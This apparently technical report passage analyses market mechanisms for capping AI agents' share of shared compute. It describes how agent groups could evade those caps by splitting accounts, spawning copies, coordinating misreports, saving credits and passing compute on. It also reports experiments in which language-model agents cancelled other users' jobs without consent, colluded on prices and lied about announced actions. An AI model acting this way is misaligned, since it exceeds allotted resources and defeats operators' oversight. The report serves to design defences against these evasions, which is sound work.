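None of this limits how many chips a group can take. In the earlier pool of 10 new chips and 90 old ones, the outsiders' 80 credits could secure 8 new chips and 72 old ones, but they bid everything on new chips because they have no use for old ones. The group can take all 90 old chips for a fraction of a credit and spend the rest of its 20 credits on about two new ones. It ends up with about 92% of all the chips, even though the outsiders get their 80% of the chips they can use.

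The guarantee also wouldn't limit the group unless the outsiders together matched its spending on every good, including goods they don't need. If the outsiders want only 30 of 100 identical chips, they bid 8.6 credits against the group's 20, and the group gets the other 70 chips, the same number as in the Fisher market.

### How much strategic behaviour can cost

The price of anarchy is the best achievable Nash social welfare divided by that of the worst Nash equilibrium. A price of anarchy of 2 means that strategic behaviour can at most halve the budget-weighted geometric mean of utilities. An individual buyer can lose more than half, though never so much that it falls below the minimum described above. Brânzei and colleagues give these bounds, where $n$ is the number of buyers and $\epsilon$ is any small positive number:

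| Utilities | Fisher market mechanism | Trading Post |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Between 1.445 and 2 | Between 1.445 and 2 |
| Leontief | $n$ | At most $1+\epsilon$, with a small minimum bid |
| Any concave utility | Can reach $n$ | At most 2 |

The proof of the Trading Post's bound of 2 compares a Nash equilibrium with the allocation $x^*$ that has the highest Nash social welfare. Suppose there is one unit of each good and at least two buyers want each good. Let $u_i$ be buyer $i$'s utility in the equilibrium and $p_j$ the price of good $j$ there.

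1. Buyer $i$ withdraws its bids and re-bids to get a scaled-down copy of its bundle in $x^*$, with $x^*_{ij}/\beta_i$ units of each good. It picks the smallest $\beta_i$ that its budget allows.
2. After the withdrawal, the others' spending on good $j$ is $p'_j \le p_j$. The new bid $b'_{ij}$ must pay for the buyer's fraction of the new price, so $b'_{ij} = (x^*_{ij}/\beta_i)(p'_j + b'_{ij})$. Adding this up over all goods, and using $x^*_{ij} \le 1$, gives
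$$B_i\,\beta_i = \sum_j x^*_{ij}(p'_j + b'_{ij}) \le \sum_j x^*_{ij}\,p_j + B_i.$$
3. With linear utility, the new bundle is worth $u_i(x^*)/\beta_i$. No change of bids helps a buyer in a Nash equilibrium, so $u_i(x^*)/u_i \le \beta_i$.
4. Multiply by $B_i$ and add up over all buyers. The prices add up to at most $B$, so
$$\sum_i B_i\,\frac{u_i(x^*)}{u_i} \le B + \sum_j p_j \le 2B.$$

The budget-weighted average of the ratios $u_i(x^*)/u_i$ is therefore at most 2. Their weighted geometric mean, which is the ratio of the two levels of Nash social welfare, cannot exceed that average. The argument extends to concave utilities with a small adjustment, because a bundle divided by $\beta_i$ keeps at least $1/\beta_i$ of its value.

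The proof for the Fisher market mechanism with linear utilities follows the same plan, but replaces step 2 with the earlier lemma that one buyer's new report can raise prices by at most that buyer's budget in total. The lemma fails with Leontief utilities because a single report can shift all the credits in the market onto one good.

In the worst case for Leontief utilities, each of $n$ agents has one credit and needs a different good, but all of them report that they need every good in equal proportions. Each gets $1/n$ of everything, so with 100 agents each does 1% of the work it could do. An agent cannot do better by being the only one to report honestly. If it reports only the good it needs, the other 99 still claim to need as much of that good as of every other. That good becomes the bottleneck, and the honest agent still gets 1% of it.

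The same waste would not last in the Trading Post. If all 100 agents spread their credits evenly across the goods, an agent that moves its whole credit to the good it needs raises its share of that good from 1% to about 50%.

The lower bound of 1.445 comes from a market in which some buyers have credits to spare. It has about 100 agents with one credit each, and as many chip types. Thirty-seven of the agents can each use only one type. The other 63 each have a type that almost nobody else wants, so they get it for next to nothing and spend the rest of their credits on the 37 types the other agents need, though these are almost useless to them. In equilibrium, the 37 agents get about 37% of the chips they need. The 63 agents have roughly 63% of the credits but get 86% of all the chips. A low price of anarchy is therefore weak evidence that a group stays near its budget share.

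### When no equilibrium exists

In the previous section's first example, each buyer has one credit, buyer 1 values only good 1, and buyer 2 values both goods at 0.5. Buyer 2 can get all of good 2 with any positive bid, since nobody else wants it. Its utility is 0.74 if it bids 0.1 on good 2 and 0.75 if it bids 0.01. Its utility keeps rising slightly as the bid shrinks, but if it bids zero, it loses good 2 and its utility drops to 0.25. Buyer 2 therefore has no best bid, and the market has no Nash equilibrium. According to Feldman and colleagues, there is none even if buyers choose their bids at random.

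For linear utilities, an equilibrium always exists if at least two buyers want each good. Otherwise, the operator can set a minimum bid, below which a buyer gets nothing. Buyer 2 then bids exactly the minimum on good 2. Feldman and colleagues note that the operator has to find the right minimum. A tiny minimum lets the market reach an equilibrium, but buyer 2 still gets close to 75% of the machines. To limit buyer 2's share, the operator needs a reserve price, which grows with the amount a buyer takes.

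With Leontief utilities, the Trading Post can lack an equilibrium even when everyone wants every good. Brânzei and colleagues give an example, adapted here to chips and memory, of two buyers with equal budgets. The first buyer needs equal fractions of both goods, and the second needs a fraction of the chips nine times as large as its fraction of the memory. In an equilibrium, the first would hold equal fractions of the two goods, leaving the second with equal fractions as well. The second would then have too much memory and would move credits from memory to chips. The first would have to do the same to keep its bundle balanced, so both would keep cutting their bids on memory without ever reaching zero.

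This happens because memory is plentiful, so its price in the Fisher market is zero, and in the Trading Post no one can receive a good whose price is zero. Brânzei and colleagues prove that with Leontief utilities, the Trading Post has an exact equilibrium only if all the Fisher market prices are positive, and that agents then get the same utilities as in the Fisher market with truthful reports.

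A small minimum bid fixes the remaining cases. In equilibrium, a buyer that has more of a good than it can use bids exactly the minimum $\Delta$ on it, because otherwise it would move credits elsewhere. With $m$ goods, such a buyer wastes at most $(m-1)\Delta$ credits. If the smallest budget is one credit and $\Delta$ is below both $\epsilon/m^2$ and $1/m$, an equilibrium exists and the price of anarchy is at most $1+\epsilon$. For example, with four goods, a minimum bid of 0.3% of the smallest budget keeps the loss within 5%.

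The minimum bid slightly weakens the guarantee for outsiders, because an outsider may have to bid more than it wants on a cheap good. Its secure fraction of each good falls from $B_i/B$ to no less than

$$\frac{B_i}{B}\left(1 - \frac{\Delta(m-1)}{B_i}\right).$$

For an outsider with 20 of 100 credits, four goods and a minimum bid of 0.06 credits, this is 19.8%.

The repaired mechanism also removes most of agent 1's gain in the previous section's chips-and-memory example. Agent 1 had two thirds of the credits. It misreported in the Fisher market and so did 25% more work and held 75% of all resources. In the Trading Post, with 100 credits and a minimum bid of one credit, it gets 68% of the chips and 35% of the memory. It does about 1% more work than in the honest market and holds 51% of the resources.

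*Optimal Nash Equilibria for Bandwidth Allocation* (Plaut, 2019) replaces the minimum bid with a "free" bid. If nobody offers credits for a good, buyers that made the free bid get as much of it as they can use. If they ask for more than exists, all of them lose everything they would have received in that round. For buyers that need equal amounts of several goods and have equal budgets, every Nash equilibrium then has the highest possible Nash social welfare. Plaut also proves that no mechanism in which honest reporting is always a buyer's best strategy can achieve this. A hostile agent could exploit the penalty by asking for a nearly exhausted good, which would wipe out the allocations of others that made the free bid.

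### Choosing between the two mechanisms

With a single chip type, both mechanisms produce the same allocation, because each divides the chips in proportion to the credits spent. The same is true if each type has its own credits. The Trading Post is simpler to run in these cases, which may be common. At Google, Deng and colleagues solve a separate market for each generation of AI chip, because teams specify the generation they need and rarely convert a job to run on another. Google's teams do not report utility functions either. *Quota Marketplace* describes an automated bidder that turns each team's credit balance, income and settings into a bid.

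If jobs need chips, memory and bandwidth in fixed proportions, the Trading Post with a small minimum bid is clearly better than the Fisher market mechanism. False reports can wipe out almost all the value the Fisher mechanism could get from such a pool, while the Trading Post stays close to the best outcome without the operator knowing what any job needs.

When chip types can replace one another, the choice of mechanism depends on what the operator can measure. If it can log how much work each agent does per hour on each type, it can compute the Fisher market from those measurements and keep the gains from trade that A and B lost through strategic bidding. If it can see only how many credits agents spend and what they receive, the Trading Post is safer, especially when some outsiders urgently need one type. But the operator then can't detect manipulation by checking the logs, because bids,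 unlike reports, contain no claims to check.

How quickly the pool changes also matters, because agents in the Trading Post may need several rounds to find an equilibrium. In simulations by Feldman and colleagues with 100 machines, users who always made their best response settled within about five rounds, with total utility at about 90% of the maximum. When each user could use at most five machines, bids failed to settle with 20 to 40 users, or one to two competitors per machine. Total utility stayed high, but some users did much worse than others. An operator whose supply or demand shifts every few minutes may prefer to compute an equilibrium directly.

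## Agents that pool, split or coordinate

The gains from misreporting and strategic bidding described so far went to buyers who acted alone. A group of agents can also divide one budget among several accounts, bring in copies that have their own budgets, or agree on what each member reports or bids.

### Splitting one budget among many accounts

In the Trading Post, splitting a budget changes nothing. The accounts in group $S$ together get

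$$\sum_{i \in S} x_{ij} = \frac{\sum_{i \in S} b_{ij}}{\sum_k b_{kj}}\, s_j$$

of good $j$, so only the group's total bid on each good matters. If a group bids 12 credits on chips and 8 on memory while outsiders bid 48 and 32, it gets 20% of both. It still gets 20% if it spreads the same bids over 1,000 accounts. With a minimum bid, splitting can even backfire. Each of the 1,000 accounts would hold 0.02 credits, so a minimum of 0.06 would stop all of them from buying anything.

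In the Fisher market mechanism, the operator decides how to spend each buyer's budget, but an owner with several accounts can regain that control. If an owner claims through one account to want only one good, the operator spends that account's entire budget on that good. An owner with one account per good therefore decides exactly how much to spend on each.

In one example, two buyers have one credit each. Buyer 1 wants only good 1, and buyer 2 values both goods at 0.5. Buyer 2 splits its credit between two accounts. It puts 0.8 credits in the first and reports wanting only good 1, then puts 0.2 credits in the second and reports wanting only good 2. Buyer 2 gets the same bundle at the same prices as it would by reporting values of 0.9 and 0.1 from a single account.

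Buyers with Cobb-Douglas utilities can control how much they spend on each good without opening extra accounts, because the exponents they report determine that spending. Chen and colleagues' formulas for these markets divide each good in proportion to what each buyer spends on it, so the mechanism is a Trading Post in which the reports are bids.

An owner that splits its budget across several accounts gains no more than it could by misreporting its values from one account. Suppose the accounts together receive some bundle at prices $p$. If the owner had used one account and reported values proportional to $p$, every good would have had the same reported value per credit, so the same prices and bundle would still be an equilibrium. The incentive ratio bounds the gain from misreporting even in the most favourable equilibrium, so an owner with linear utility can at most double its utility,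 however many accounts it opens.

An agent that splits into several accounts can hide false reports of how much it values each chip type. An operator can catch a single account that misreports by comparing its reported values with its measured work on each type. But if each account claims to want only one type and runs only on that type, the operator has nothing to compare. Splitting also defeats a check that ranks accounts by their largest share of any chip type, because 50 accounts with 2% each look harmless. Both checks work again if the operator combines each owner's accounts.

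Some rules reward splitting an account or merging several. For example, splitting saves credits when the price per chip rises with the size of the purchase. If $q$ chips cost $q^2$ credits, ten chips cost 100 credits from one account, 50 if split evenly between two accounts and 10 if split evenly among ten. *Counteracting Inequality in Markets via Convex Pricing* (2020) analyses this incentive to split with a fixed cost for each new identity, and notes that it disappears when prices are linear, as they are in a Fisher market. An operator who charged large buyers a higher rate would restore the incentive.

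The Partial Allocation mechanism stops any single buyer from gaining by misreporting, but it can still give buyers a reason to merge their accounts. With one chip type, 20 users who each have 1% of the credits keep 37% of their shares, or 7.4% of the pool in total. If they merge into one account with 20% of the credits, they keep 41% of their combined share, or 8.2% of the pool.

Splitting is more dangerous when participants trade goods they already hold. *On Sybil Proofness in Competitive Combinatorial Exchanges* (2025) describes an owner who holds good A and wants good B to go with it. The owner splits into two identities with half of A each, one claiming to want only A and the other only B. The price calculation treats them as separate participants, which can push up the price of B and leave the owner better off. In networks where each participant shares resources with two neighbours in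 a ring, Cheng and Zhou proved in *An Improved Incentive Ratio of the Resource Sharing on Cycles* (2019) that splitting can at most triple a participant's utility. Earlier work had placed the largest possible gain between a factor of two and four.

### Copies that bring new budgets

Splitting leaves the group's total budget unchanged, but copying can increase it. Suppose the operator gives every agent one credit, and the outsiders have 80 credits in total. A group of $n$ agents then has a budget share of $n/(n+80)$, which it can raise by starting more copies. The table compares this rule with a budget of 20 credits for the whole group.

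| Agents in the group | Group's share if each agent gets one credit | Credits per agent if the group gets 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20% | 1 |
| 80 | 50% | 0.25 |
| 320 | 80% | 0.06 |
| 10,000 | 99.2% | 0.002 |

With 10,000 copies, about as many agents as OpenAI used on the Navier–Stokes problem, the outsiders would get less than one chip in a pool of 100. A reserve price doesn't help, because it limits the group to $B_S/r$ chips and copying raises $B_S$.

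The budget therefore has to belong to the group or its owner, and every copy has to draw on it. The operator then doesn't need to know how many agents are running, only which accounts belong to the group. Which agents should share a budget depends on what the limit is for. If the operator wants to limit one company, the company's budget should cover every agent it runs. If the operator wants to limit all copies of one model, a budget for each user fails because many users may run that model, so all their copies would have to spend from one common budget.

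Members may also pool credits. Suppose 20 members have one credit each and half of them have no work this hour. If they cannot transfer credits, the group spends 10 credits while outsiders spend 80, and it gets 11% of a single chip type. If idle members can pass their credits on, the group spends all 20 and gets 20%. Pooling inside the group cannot take it past its budget, but if the operator set that budget by watching what members usually spend, the group can claim more than the operator expected. Credits from outsiders do raise the group's budget, so the operator has to block those transfers.

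### Coordinated reports and bids

A coalition is a set of buyers who choose their reports together. In their 2016 paper on strategic behaviour in Fisher markets, Chen and colleagues show that a coalition's utility gain is at most a factor of

$$\frac{1}{1-s},$$

where $s$ is the coalition's maximum share. For a single buyer, they use the term for the largest fraction of any one good. A short argument gives the same bound for a coalition if $s$ is the largest fraction of any good that it would get under honest reports.

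With linear utilities, outsiders would buy at least a fraction $1-s$ of every good at the honest prices. If all prices fell to $1-s$ times their honest level, the outsiders' credits would buy $1/(1-s)$ times as much, and they would demand at least the whole supply of every good. The coalition therefore cannot push any price below that level, whatever it reports. Each member's credits buy at most $1/(1-s)$ times as much as before, so its utility can rise by at most the same factor.

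At a maximum share of 20%, the factor is 1.25, so a coalition that wants only compute, and would get 20% of it if it were honest, could reach 25%. At 90%, the factor is 10, which doesn't limit the coalition as a whole because it can't get more than the entire pool anyway, but one member with a small budget could still gain a great deal.

The maximum share $s$ can be larger than the budget share. In the two-chip example, agent B had 40% of the credits but got all of chip type T, so $s$ is 1 and the formula gives no limit. An operator who relies on this bound has to check the group's share of every chip type.

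Huang and colleagues found limits on how much a coalition can gain by misreporting in markets with equal budgets and linear utilities. In a coalition of $c$ members, at least one member cannot more than double its utility, but one member can multiply its utility by up to $c+1$ without making any other member worse off. Both results follow because, if each member's honest utility counts as 1, the members' gains add up to at most $c$. The coalition can spread this total evenly or concentrate it on one member.

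If all members value the goods the same way, as copies of one model on similar work might, the coalition is equivalent to one buyer with their combined budget. The bound for a single buyer then applies to it, so a coalition with 20% of the credits can get at most 36% of the compute, and one with 90% can get at most 99%.

An example from Huang and colleagues shows how a coalition can get this much. Suppose there are 100 buyers with one credit each and 100 machines, each of a different type. The coalition's 20 members value all machines equally. The 80 outsiders cannot use the first 20 machines and value the rest equally. If everyone is honest, every machine costs one credit and the coalition gets 20.

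Now all 20 members claim almost no interest in the first 20 machines. The prices of those machines fall nearly to zero, and the group still gets them because nobody else wants them. The members spend almost all their credits on the other 80 machines. They contribute about 20 of the 100 credits spent there, so they get about 16 of those machines. The group ends up with nearly 36 machines, which it could split evenly at about 1.8 per member. It could also give one member about 17 and each of the others the one machine it would have had anyway.

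A member who tried this alone would gain only about 1%, because the other 19 would keep buying the first 20 machines, which would keep their prices up. Group members limit each other's gains when they compete, and coordination removes that limit.

The Trading Post does not solve this problem. If all 20 members bid for themselves, each puts about 4% of its credit on the machines outsiders want, and the group gets 20.8 machines in the Nash equilibrium. If they coordinate, they can bid almost nothing on the first 20 machines and get nearly 36, as in the Fisher market. The outsiders keep 64 of the 80 machines they can use, which is the 80% their budgets guarantee them. A reserve price of one credit per machine would hold the group to 20 under either mechanism, because the reserve price doesn't depend on what members report or bid.

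To coordinate this way, the members would only need to know which machines the outsiders ignore. Copies of the same model might reach the same plan without exchanging messages.

### Passing compute on after buying it

Coordination becomes more powerful when one agent can buy compute and let another use it. This is easy, since the buyer only has to run the other agent's job on its own chips. In the example above, the group could give all 36 machines to a single member. Human buyers might object to giving up their share, but agents that work for the same owner have no reason to.

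Members can also get around individual limits by passing compute to one another. Suppose each of ten members may hold two chips, and only one has a large job. The group uses two chips if members can't transfer compute, but 20 if the other nine each buy two chips and run parts of the large job. Every member stays within its limit, and each new copy lets the group use two more chips. To limit the group, a quota must apply to the members' combined holdings.

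Transfers from outsiders increase the group's total compute, unlike transfers within it. In the earlier pool of 100 chips, the outsiders had 80 credits but only enough work for 30 chips, and a reserve price of one credit held the group to 20. The outsiders can spend their other 50 credits on 50 chips and let the group use them. They lose nothing by doing this, because leftover credits are worthless. The group then uses 70 chips, the same number as without a reserve price. To prevent this, the operator has to count compute by whose work it does rather than by who bought it.

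If agents sell compute to each other for credits, they earn part of their budgets. Misreporting can then bring them unbounded gains, as *The Incentive Ratio in Exchange Economies* describes.

### AI agents that share a budget

Several recent experiments have put language-model agents into markets and shared pools, mostly without fixed budgets for individual agents. The closest to a compute pool is in *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026), where four to 16 researchers' agents shared a single overnight token budget and tokens had no price. In one scenario, four researchers had 92 jobs that needed 288 million output tokens, but the budget was 100 million.

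Any agent could put up to 100 workers on a job. When total demand passed the cluster's rate limit, the scheduler divided capacity among jobs in proportion to their demand. The agents in effect chose their own weights, as in the proportional-share systems that motivate fixed budgets. Contention also wasted tokens, because the scheduler threw away the partial output of interrupted jobs and charged the budget again when it reran them.

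Paliskara and colleagues scored each run by the value of the completed jobs, as a percentage of the value the best possible plan would achieve. A single coordinator serving all the researchers reached 64% with Claude Opus 5 and 32% with Claude Sonnet 5. When each researcher had a separate agent and the agents could exchange messages, the scores were 30% and 12%. Without messages, the scores were 7% and 2%.

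Larger teams often failed because agents did nothing. As teams grew from four to 16 agents, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10% with Sonnet 5, and from 82% to 25% with GPT-5.6-sol. This differs from the rush to grab capacity that theory would predict among buyers who pursue only their own interest. But the jobs started automatically, so an agent that did nothing still spent tokens.

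GPT and Qwen models cancelled or cut back other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, compared with 0.59 times for Sonnet 5 and zero for Opus 5. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it, so an operator who looked only at total output might miss the problem. Individual budgets would have stopped one researcher's jobs from using up another's tokens, but they would not have stopped agents from cancelling each other's jobs, which only access rules can prevent.

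Paliskara and colleagues also gave the Claude teams a lead agent with no jobs of its own. This raised scores at every team size, by 13 to 57 percentage points. Such a lead could also organise the members' bids as if they were one buyer, which is a drawback for an operator who wants to limit the group.

More communication does not always help agents, though. In a second environment, agents booked urgent patients into a full clinic and could leave notes on shared records. Opus 5 teams succeeded in 81% of cases without direct messages and 70% with them. An operator therefore can't assume that blocking messages will stop agents from working together, especially if the agents can read and write shared records.

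### A market where budgets can grow

In *Diagon*, Liu, Shang and Jin (2026) built a market in which agents pay each other for work such as coding and data analysis. It had 25 agents, five running on each of five small or inexpensive models, and each experiment ran for 24 rounds with ten random seeds. All agents started with the same balance, but they could earn more, so the starting budget didn't limit later spending. Every six rounds, the market removed the poorest agent and copied the richest.

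Each agent received tasks it was not allowed to do itself. It collected sealed bids from other agents, chose one and judged the finished work. It had to pay at least half the agreed price and could decide whether to pay the rest. After subtracting the cost of compute, the market produced 1.58 times as much value per completed task as agents that did their own tasks. Final balances were also somewhat more equal.

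That is a real gain from trade, but agents often misjudged the work they bought. Payment was only weakly related to quality for work that scored in the lower half of the quality scale without failing completely. Agents also underpaid for 14% of adequate work. Liu and colleagues found that agents formed two-way trading relationships far more often than expected by chance. When agents could see which model each partner used, they strongly preferred partners of their own model family, and trade between families fell sharply.

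If this preference carries over to a compute pool, copies of one model might favour each other when they pass on compute. Liu and colleagues did not test that. Their agents bought finished work, and the market had no outsiders for a model family to disadvantage. The experiment does show why a starting balance is a poor cap, since successful agents can accumulate money and multiply.

### Whether agents collude

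Language models can keep bids low under the Trading Post's allocation rule. In the single-resource experiment by Yao and colleagues, two Gemini agents had no fixed budget, and each agent's net value was the value of its share minus its bid. In the Nash equilibrium, both bid 0.5 and each gets a net value of 0.5. If both bid 0.1, their shares stay the same and each gets a net value of 0.9.

When Yao and colleagues told the agents only to maximise their gain in the current round, the agents moved to the Nash equilibrium. The researchers then gave them a prompt that explained the benefit of lowering bids together and suggested how to signal cooperation. The agents cut their bids and ended near the best joint outcome without communicating directly. This shows that they could carry out such a plan, but it is little evidence about whether they would think of it unprompted.

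The same plan would be pointless in a Fisher market where credits expire each round, because if all buyers halve their bids, the allocation stays the same and the credits they save are worthless. The plan becomes profitable if agents can save credits for later. To get more compute in the current round, a group has to work against the outsiders, as in the example with 100 machines. Yao and colleagues did not test that.

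In groups of more than two, agents came to cooperate when each could see the others' individual actions. When they saw only the total, they acted erratically, even though the total was all they needed to calculate their payoffs. A Trading Post that publishes only total bids might therefore make it harder for agents with different owners to coordinate, but it would not hinder a group with its own message channel.

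In a related game about production levels, Yao and colleagues made one agent stop cooperating. The other retaliated in that round and cooperated again once the first backed down. Cooperation also weakened as the announced final round approached. A permanent compute market has no final round, so agents that learn to cooperate there would not have this reason to stop.

Pricing experiments suggest the same, although they involve sellers with no budgets. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) describes earlier work in which two GPT-4 agents, told to maximise long-run profit, set prices for 300 periods. According to Yao and colleagues, such agents can reach prices above the competitive level. *Who Leads and Who Collects* also reports evidence that pairs of models from different providers collude about as much as pairs of the same model.

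*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) studied markets in which language models acted as both buyers and sellers. Sellers colluded significantly more when they could send each other messages. Mixing different models did not always reduce collusion, so an operator should not rely on model variety to prevent it. Oversight reduced collusion, but when an authority figure pressed the agents for more profit, they colluded sooner and more strongly, and tended to put profit ahead of avoiding detection.

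Agreements between agents with different interests may still be fragile. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) had models announce an action publicly and then choose what to do. The rate of lying averaged 56.6% across nine models and ranged from 29.4% for Qwen3-30B to 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash. The average hardly changed as groups grew from three to five agents. This should make it harder for agents with different owners to keep to a joint plan, but copies with the same owner and goal have little reason to break one.

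### Copies that act alike without a plan

Agents can also act alike when nobody intends it. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) had agents choose between two services, A and B, with limited capacity. In one test, the nine remaining agents could have completed a total of eight jobs by dividing themselves well between the services. They could not see each other's choices, and all received the same prompt.

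When the agents learned that an earlier job had succeeded at A, they could all choose A and leave B idle. Agents that picked A at random with a probability of 81% would have completed 7.29 jobs on average, more than the agents completed when all nine chose A. The services had no prices. In a compute market, such a rush would make A more expensive and B cheaper, giving some agents a reason to switch. But if identical agents all respond to the new prices in the same way, they may all move to B next.

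A thousand agents that respond alike can move prices as much as one buyer with their combined budget, although they may use that influence badly. This is a good reason to count copies as one group even when there is no evidence that they planned to coordinate.

### Exaggeration and automatic bidders

Evidence on whether agents would exaggerate their demand is more indirect. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) tested language models in procedures that match participants to places according to their stated preferences, with no budgets or prices. The agents mostly told the truth in two procedures where lying cannot help, but some misreported their preferences in two others where it can.

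The agents' lies seemed deliberate when the agents knew everyone's preferences and how many places were available. The lies were not always skilful, and under one procedure they often left the agents who told them worse off. This is a reason to keep buyers' reported values hidden from one another in a compute market, though agents may still infer them from prices over many rounds.

*Inference Auctions* (2026) comes closer to the budgets of a Fisher market. It proposes an auction for capacity on busy language-model servers. Automatic bidders have fixed budgets and adjust their bids to what they have already spent. The payment rule gives a bidder acting alone a reason to bid truthfully in each auction, but *Inference Auctions* leaves resistance to collusion for future work. The bidders follow a set algorithm, so the experiments don't show what a language model would do with the same budget.

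## Keeping the limit in force over time

A budget that limits a group in one round may not limit it over many rounds, because the group can save. Suppose the operator issues 100 credits each round, 10 to the group and 90 to outsiders, who spend all of theirs every round. If the group buys nothing for nine rounds, it has 100 credits in the tenth against the outsiders' 90, and in a pool with one chip type it can take 53% of the machines.

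Over the ten rounds, the group has used an average of only 5.3% of the machines, about half its share of the credits. Saving reduces its total compute here because each extra credit it spends in a round buys less than the one before. An operator who only wants to limit average use might not object to saving, but one who worries about what the group could do with half the pool for a short time should object. A short time can be enough, since OpenAI's agents worked on the Navier–Stokes problem for only 88 hours.

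Saving can also raise the group's average when outsiders spend unevenly. Suppose outsiders spend 150 credits in each daytime round and 30 in each night round, while the group still receives 10 per round. If the group spends its credits as it receives them, it gets 6% of the machines by day and 25% at night, an average of 16%. If it saves its daytime credits for the night, it gets nothing by day and 40% at night, an average of 20%, which is twice its share of the credits.

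### Expiry, balance limits and spending limits

The operator can make credits expire, limit how many the group may hold, or limit how many it may spend per round. The table shows what the group can do under each rule after buying nothing for nine rounds, if outsiders keep spending 90 credits a round.

| Rule for the group | Most it can spend in one round | Highest share of machines | Rounds it can keep that share |
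|---|---|---|---|
| No limit on saving | 100 | 53% | 1 |
| Credits last three rounds | 30 | 25% | 1 |
| Balance of at most 22.5 credits | 22.5 | 20% | 1 |
| Spending of at most 22.5 credits a round | 22.5 | 20% | 7 |
| Credits last one round | 10 | 10% | No end |

The operator can hold the group to 20% in every round by setting either the balance limit or the spending limit with the earlier budget formula for a share cap. The formula gives the 22.5 credits in the table. Both limits allow the same peak, but a spending limit lets the group keep its savings, so it can stay at 20% for seven rounds. A balance limit is better if a long burst is as worrying as a high one.

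Having credits expire after every round is the strictest rule, and it hurts users whose needs come in bursts. An outsider with 10% of the credits who needs compute in one round out of ten would get 10% of the pool in that round, compared with 53% if it could save its credits. Expiry also encourages everyone to spend credits on work of little value before they expire.

If the operator lets outsiders save credits and makes only the group's credits expire, the group's share can still rise in rounds when outsiders spend less. For example, if outsiders spend only 30 credits in a quiet round, the group's 10 credits buy 25% of the machines. Firmly limiting the group's share in every round still requires a top-up bid or a quota.

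Saving also weakens the cap that a reserve price sets. At a reserve price of one credit per chip, a group with 10 credits can get at most 10 chips, but if it saves up 100 credits, it can get as many as 100. To hold the group to $R/r$ chips in any round, the operator has to combine the reserve price $r$ with a spending limit of $R$ credits per round.

### What agents can secure over many rounds

*The Remarkable Robustness of the Repeated Fisher Market* (Gorokh, Banerjee and Iyer, 2019) studies a repeated market in which credits carry over between rounds. Every agent gets a stock of credits at the start. In each round, every item is auctioned separately, and the highest bidder wins and pays its bid. What an agent wants changes at random from round to round. An agent may want several items at once, but the paper assumes that having one item never makes another more valuable to it. This rules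 out, for example, a job that can't run on fewer than eight chips.

Their benchmark is an agent's ideal utility, the most it could get from its fair share of the items if it could choose which ones and had no competition. With one item per round, let $\alpha$ be the agent's share of all the credits, $V$ the item's value to it in a random round, and $\rho(V)$ the probability that it takes an item of that value. Its ideal utility per round is

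$$v^* = \max_{\rho}\ \mathbb{E}[V\rho(V)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[\rho(V)] \le \alpha.$$

Suppose an agent with 10% of the credits has an urgent job in a tenth of the rounds, and values the item at 10 in those rounds and at 1 in the rest. Ideally it would get the item in exactly the urgent rounds, for an average utility of 1 per round. If it got the item in a random tenth of the rounds instead, its average would be 0.19.

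Gorokh and colleagues proved that, over a long run, each agent can secure about half of its ideal utility whatever the other agents do, without knowing their preferences or strategies.

An example shows where the half comes from when there is one item per round. Suppose there are 1,000 rounds and 1,000 credits, of which the agent has 100. It bids 2 credits whenever it has an urgent job, which happens in about 100 rounds. The other agents have 900 credits, so they can match or beat a bid of 2 in at most 450 rounds. They can't tell which rounds are urgent for the agent, so they block it in at most about 45% of its urgent rounds. That leaves about 55 urgent rounds it could win, and it has enough credits to win 50.

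A fixed bid other than 2 would not improve the guarantee. At a bid of $b$, the agent's budget covers a fraction $1/b$ of its urgent rounds, while a rival with nearly all the credits leaves it about $1-1/b$ of those rounds. The smaller of these two fractions is largest at $b=2$, where both are a half.

*Online Resource Sharing* (Lin, Hall and colleagues, 2025) raised the guarantee to $2-\sqrt{2}$, or about 59% of ideal utility, by having the agent choose its bid at random. This prevents rivals who know that an agent always bids 2 from blocking it while spending as little of their budgets as possible. The paper also showed that no bidding rule that stays the same throughout can guarantee more than 60% in this auction.

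No mechanism can guarantee every agent more than $1-1/e$, or about 63%, of its ideal outcome. Suppose $n$ agents have equal shares, and each independently has an urgent job in a random $1/n$ of the rounds and no use for the item otherwise. Ideally, each agent would get the item in all its urgent rounds, so together they would need every round. But nobody has an urgent job in a fraction $(1-1/n)^n$ of the rounds, or about 37% when there are many agents. In other rounds, several agents have urgent jobs and only one can get the item.

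Later work has closed or nearly closed the gap between 59% and 63%. *Robust Resource Allocation via Competitive Subsidies* (Lin, Fikioris and colleagues, 2025) reaches 62.5% with a different auction, in which each agent either asks for the item or doesn't. The operator picks a winner at random from those who ask. If $k$ agents asked, the winner pays $\frac{8}{3}\cdot\frac{k}{k+1}$ credits, which is 1.33 if nobody else asked and 1.78 if one other agent did. An agent secures the guarantee just by asking whenever the item's value to it is in the top fraction $\alpha$ of its values.

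Csóka (2026), in *A 1.283 Price-of-Anarchy Bound for the Repeated Virtual First-Price Auction*, returned to the ordinary auction and let the agent adjust its bids to the credits and rounds that remain. If $Q(u)$ is the value that the item exceeds in a fraction $1-u$ of the rounds, the agent can secure a long-run average utility of

$$\phi(\alpha) = \int_0^1 Q(u)\,u^{1/\alpha-1}\,du.$$

If the agent always values the item equally, this is its share $\alpha$ of the item's value. If the agent has urgent jobs in a fraction $\alpha$ of the rounds and no other use for the item, it secures $1-(1-\alpha)^{1/\alpha}$ of its ideal utility. That is 65% for a share of 10%, and never less than $1-1/e$. No other pattern of demand gives a worse ratio, and many give a much better one. An agent with a 10% share whose values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 secures 96%.

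Csóka's guarantee holds even if all the other agents pool their information and coordinate their bids, but it assumes that an agent's values are independent from one round to the next. This assumption fails for many AI jobs, because an agent that needs chips for a training run this hour will probably need them in the next hour too.

### A guaranteed minimum sets no maximum

These theorems guarantee each agent a minimum but generally don't limit the most it can get. In the ordinary auction, as in a single-round market, a group can take whatever outsiders leave and pay almost nothing for it.

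The credits also don't limit use at any one moment. At a price of one credit per round, the group could spend its 100 credits to win 100 rounds in a row and hold the whole resource throughout. It could also increase its share of the remaining credits by waiting. If outsiders spend 500 of their 900 credits before the group spends any, the group's share rises from 10% to 20%.

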